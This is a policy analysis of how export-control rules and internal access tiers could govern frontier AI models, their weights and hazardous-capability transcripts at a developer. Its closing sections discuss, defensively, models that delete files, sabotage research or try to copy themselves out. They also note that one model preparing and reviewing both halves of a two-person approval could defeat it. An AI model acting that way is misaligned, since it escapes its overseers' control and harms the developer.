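**Use with safeguards removed.** The 150 people with this access include safety researchers who need to see what the model does without its usual refusals. The company interviews all of them, because interviewing only the foreign nationals would miss most insiders and could lead to a discrimination claim. If its own security staff conduct the interviews, California's rules on outside investigators don't apply. For testers from other organizations, *Secure Third Party Access to Frontier AI* (2026), from the British defense think tank RUSI, offers a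 matrix that relates kinds of access to their risks.

**Hazardous-capability evaluations.** The company can't avoid sorting people by legal status for these evaluations, because a model's accurate answer about a weapon may be ITAR technical data. A German or Chinese biologist can write the questions and analyze the scores while the company applies to DDTC for authorization to share the raw answers, but the application for the Chinese biologist would probably fail.

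The company should keep the list of restricted subjects short, because each exclusion deprives it of expertise. *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity* (Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel, 2025) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI all disclosed between June and August 2025 that their models' knowledge of biology frequently exceeded that of human experts. It also argues that rules meant to prevent bioweapons may be increasing the risk. This could happen, for example, if the rules keep the best-qualified tester from seeing a transcript.

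**Copying of weights.** Many researchers need to run experiments on the weights, but very few need to copy them elsewhere. Interpretability researchers, for instance, have to read a model's weights to study its internal workings. Thiergart and colleagues propose keeping the weights in isolated enclaves, where only tested and signed code can run and a physical limit on bandwidth prevents anyone from sending out the whole file. A researcher would submit an experiment and get back the results. The draft bans interactive coding inside the enclaves, which would frustrate people who are used to seeing results within seconds.

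The San Francisco company doesn't have to go that far. It can let researchers of any nationality run approved code on the weights, while capping how much data comes out and allowing only the eight custodians to make copies. At least one of the two people who approve a copy should be a custodian, as in the draft. An approver should be able to refuse without asking the manager who wants the copy.

In this table, a higher risk of breaking export law doesn't necessarily mean a higher risk of serious harm. A license is most likely to matter in the evaluation tier, because of the transcripts. Losing the weights would probably do far more damage, but no entry on the control list now names them. A company that designed its rules only to comply with export law would therefore protect the transcripts more closely than the weights.

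### If every foreign employee needed a license

If BIS sent this company a letter like the one Anthropic received in June, the company would need licenses for all 900 foreign employees, including the accountants. Those applications would add only 3 percent to the roughly 30,500 of all kinds that BIS processed in fiscal 2025, but they would about equal the number of deemed export applications that employers across the whole country filed each year in the mid-2000s.

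Ten companies of the same size would file 9,000 applications, equal to almost 30 percent of everything BIS handled in fiscal 2025. The estimate depends heavily on the share of staff who are foreign persons, which developers don't publish. If that share were 20 percent, the San Francisco company would file 600 applications, and at 50 percent it would file 1,500.

Delays would probably hurt the company more than the paperwork would. At the 2025 average of 62 days, 900 employees would spend a combined 153 years waiting for access to the model. They could do other work in the meantime, but the average understates the wait for many Chinese applicants, and everyone would wait longer if BIS slowed down. With two-year licenses, the company would file about 450 renewals a year, as well as applications for new employees. If each license named a particular model, as the June letter did, the company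 might have to apply again for each new model.

Under the four tiers, the company might apply for licenses for about 15 people. Suppose nine of the 30 testers are foreign persons, three of them Chinese. The company keeps those three away from the raw answers and applies for the other six. It also applies for perhaps nine people whose work without safeguards is likely to produce controlled technology. BIS could review 15 applications properly, but if it received 900, most would be for people who use the model for routine tasks such as drafting emails.

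BIS could reduce the load by approving employers instead of individuals, as Commerce Secretary Lutnick did on June 26 for Anthropic and the organizations on his list. The government would then depend on each company's own vetting, so it would need a way to assess that vetting.

### What carries over from the deemed export rule

The deemed export rule applies before anyone learns the technology. Control in advance makes just as much sense for model weights, because a developer can't get them back once someone has copied them. A rule that takes effect when the model goes on sale starts too late, and so does the administration's voluntary 30-day review before release, because employees may have been using the model for months by then.

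A deemed export license names a person, a technology and a purpose, and the person signs to confirm they understand the limits. Large software companies often give access to groups instead, and people stay in those groups long after they change jobs. A list of eight named people, each with a recorded reason for access, is much easier to check than a group called "research" with 600 members. The signature matters less, but it makes it harder for anyone to claim later that they didn't know the rule.

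Record-keeping carries over well to AI models, with developers logging prompts instead of files, as Khawam and Schnabel recommend. FLIR, the camera maker, had trouble showing what employees had not seen because it lacked file logs. A developer without prompt logs would have the same trouble after a foreign employee had used an internal model for six months.

The case for copying the rule's audits is more mixed. Companies have decades of experience comparing permissions with access logs, and an AI developer can adopt their methods with few changes. But GAO's reviews showed that the Commerce Department's monitoring of license conditions was weak, so outside audits of access to weights will need a better precedent.

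### What it leaves uncovered

The deemed export rule doesn't apply to citizens or green card holders who misuse their access. In October 2026 the FBI arrested an OpenAI engineer accused of planting a recording device at the company's headquarters. He has pleaded not guilty. *An FBI arrest revives fears that U.S. tech companies are hiring spies* (Dwoskin, Duncan and colleagues, 2026) reports that the engineer is a Saudi national who had lived in the United States for more than a decade and had a green card.

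Trade secret and espionage laws cover everyone, but they mostly punish people afterwards. A developer can fill this gap without any new law by applying the same checks to everyone in a tier. Logs of prompts and files still wouldn't detect a recorder in a conference room, so the company also has to search its rooms.

The rule also doesn't provide a way to decide whether a model is safe to use. A license reviewer considers who will receive the technology and where it might go next. But an unreleased model might also delete a colleague's files or sabotage an experiment, and it could do so just as easily when the user is a US citizen. The June order shows how poorly restrictions on recipients fit concerns about a model's safety, since officials who were worried about a weakness in a model's safeguards responded by cutting off access for Canadians.

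Still, a developer could adapt the procedure by requiring a named person to approve each new model before employees get it. That person would have to confirm that the company has tested the model for dangerous behavior and say which tasks it may do. The approval could come with limits and an expiry date, as a license does. The people who train the model shouldn't be the ones who sign the approval.

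The rule also depends on a list that changes slowly, or for reasons unrelated to the risk. For example, model weights were no less useful to a thief after BIS removed their entry from the list. BIS can respond faster with an is-informed letter or a temporary entry, but a letter reaches only one company, and other developers may not know what prompted it.

A developer can set internal access rules that aren't tied to the government's list of controlled technologies. Thiergart and colleagues propose that each developer set capability thresholds and give stricter protection to any model that passes them. These thresholds track risk more closely than a list of technologies does. But a developer in a hurry can move its own threshold, so it should at least publish the threshold and explain any change.

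The hardest gap to fill concerns AI agents, which can open files, run experiments and use other models with little supervision. Export law covers releases to a foreign person, meaning a human being, a company or a government. An agent is none of these, so if it reads a controlled drawing on a server in Texas, there has probably been no export. If the agent then posts a summary that includes the drawing's dimensions in a chat channel, and an Indian engineer reads it, the engineer has received the technology even though no person chose to share it.

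The existing rule partly covers this, because anyone who causes a release needs the same authorization as an exporter. If a manager tells an agent to summarize the restricted folder for the whole team, the manager has clearly caused the release. It is much harder to say who caused it if the agent found the folder while working on something else. The most likely person seems to be whoever gave the agent its permissions, and the company could be liable in any case.

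A developer can prevent most of these releases by giving an agent no more access than the person who started it has. If several people will read the results, the agent should get only what all of them may see. This makes agents less useful, since an agent that serves a team with mixed access couldn't open the evaluation transcripts. The company could run a separate agent for the testers.

Access permissions don't solve the problem of an AI agent that pursues its own goals. Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, argues in *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* that such a model inside a government agency can pose the same insider risk as a human employee, and that programs for detecting insiders haven't adapted. Interviews about foreign contacts and debts are useless for screening a model. Apollo recommends testing models before agencies deploy them and monitoring them afterwards.

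The March 2026 draft by Thiergart and colleagues lists models that try to copy themselves out or sabotage research among its threats, but it contains no measures designed specifically for them. Many of its defenses against spies should help anyway. The bandwidth limit applies whether a person or a model is sending the data, and experiments written by a model have to run in confined environments outside the enclaves. The rule that two people must approve a copy could fail if one custodian asks an agent to prepare the request and the other asks an agent to review it, because the same model may have done both jobs. The company should require each approver to check the destination and the reason personally, and agents should never hold approval credentials.
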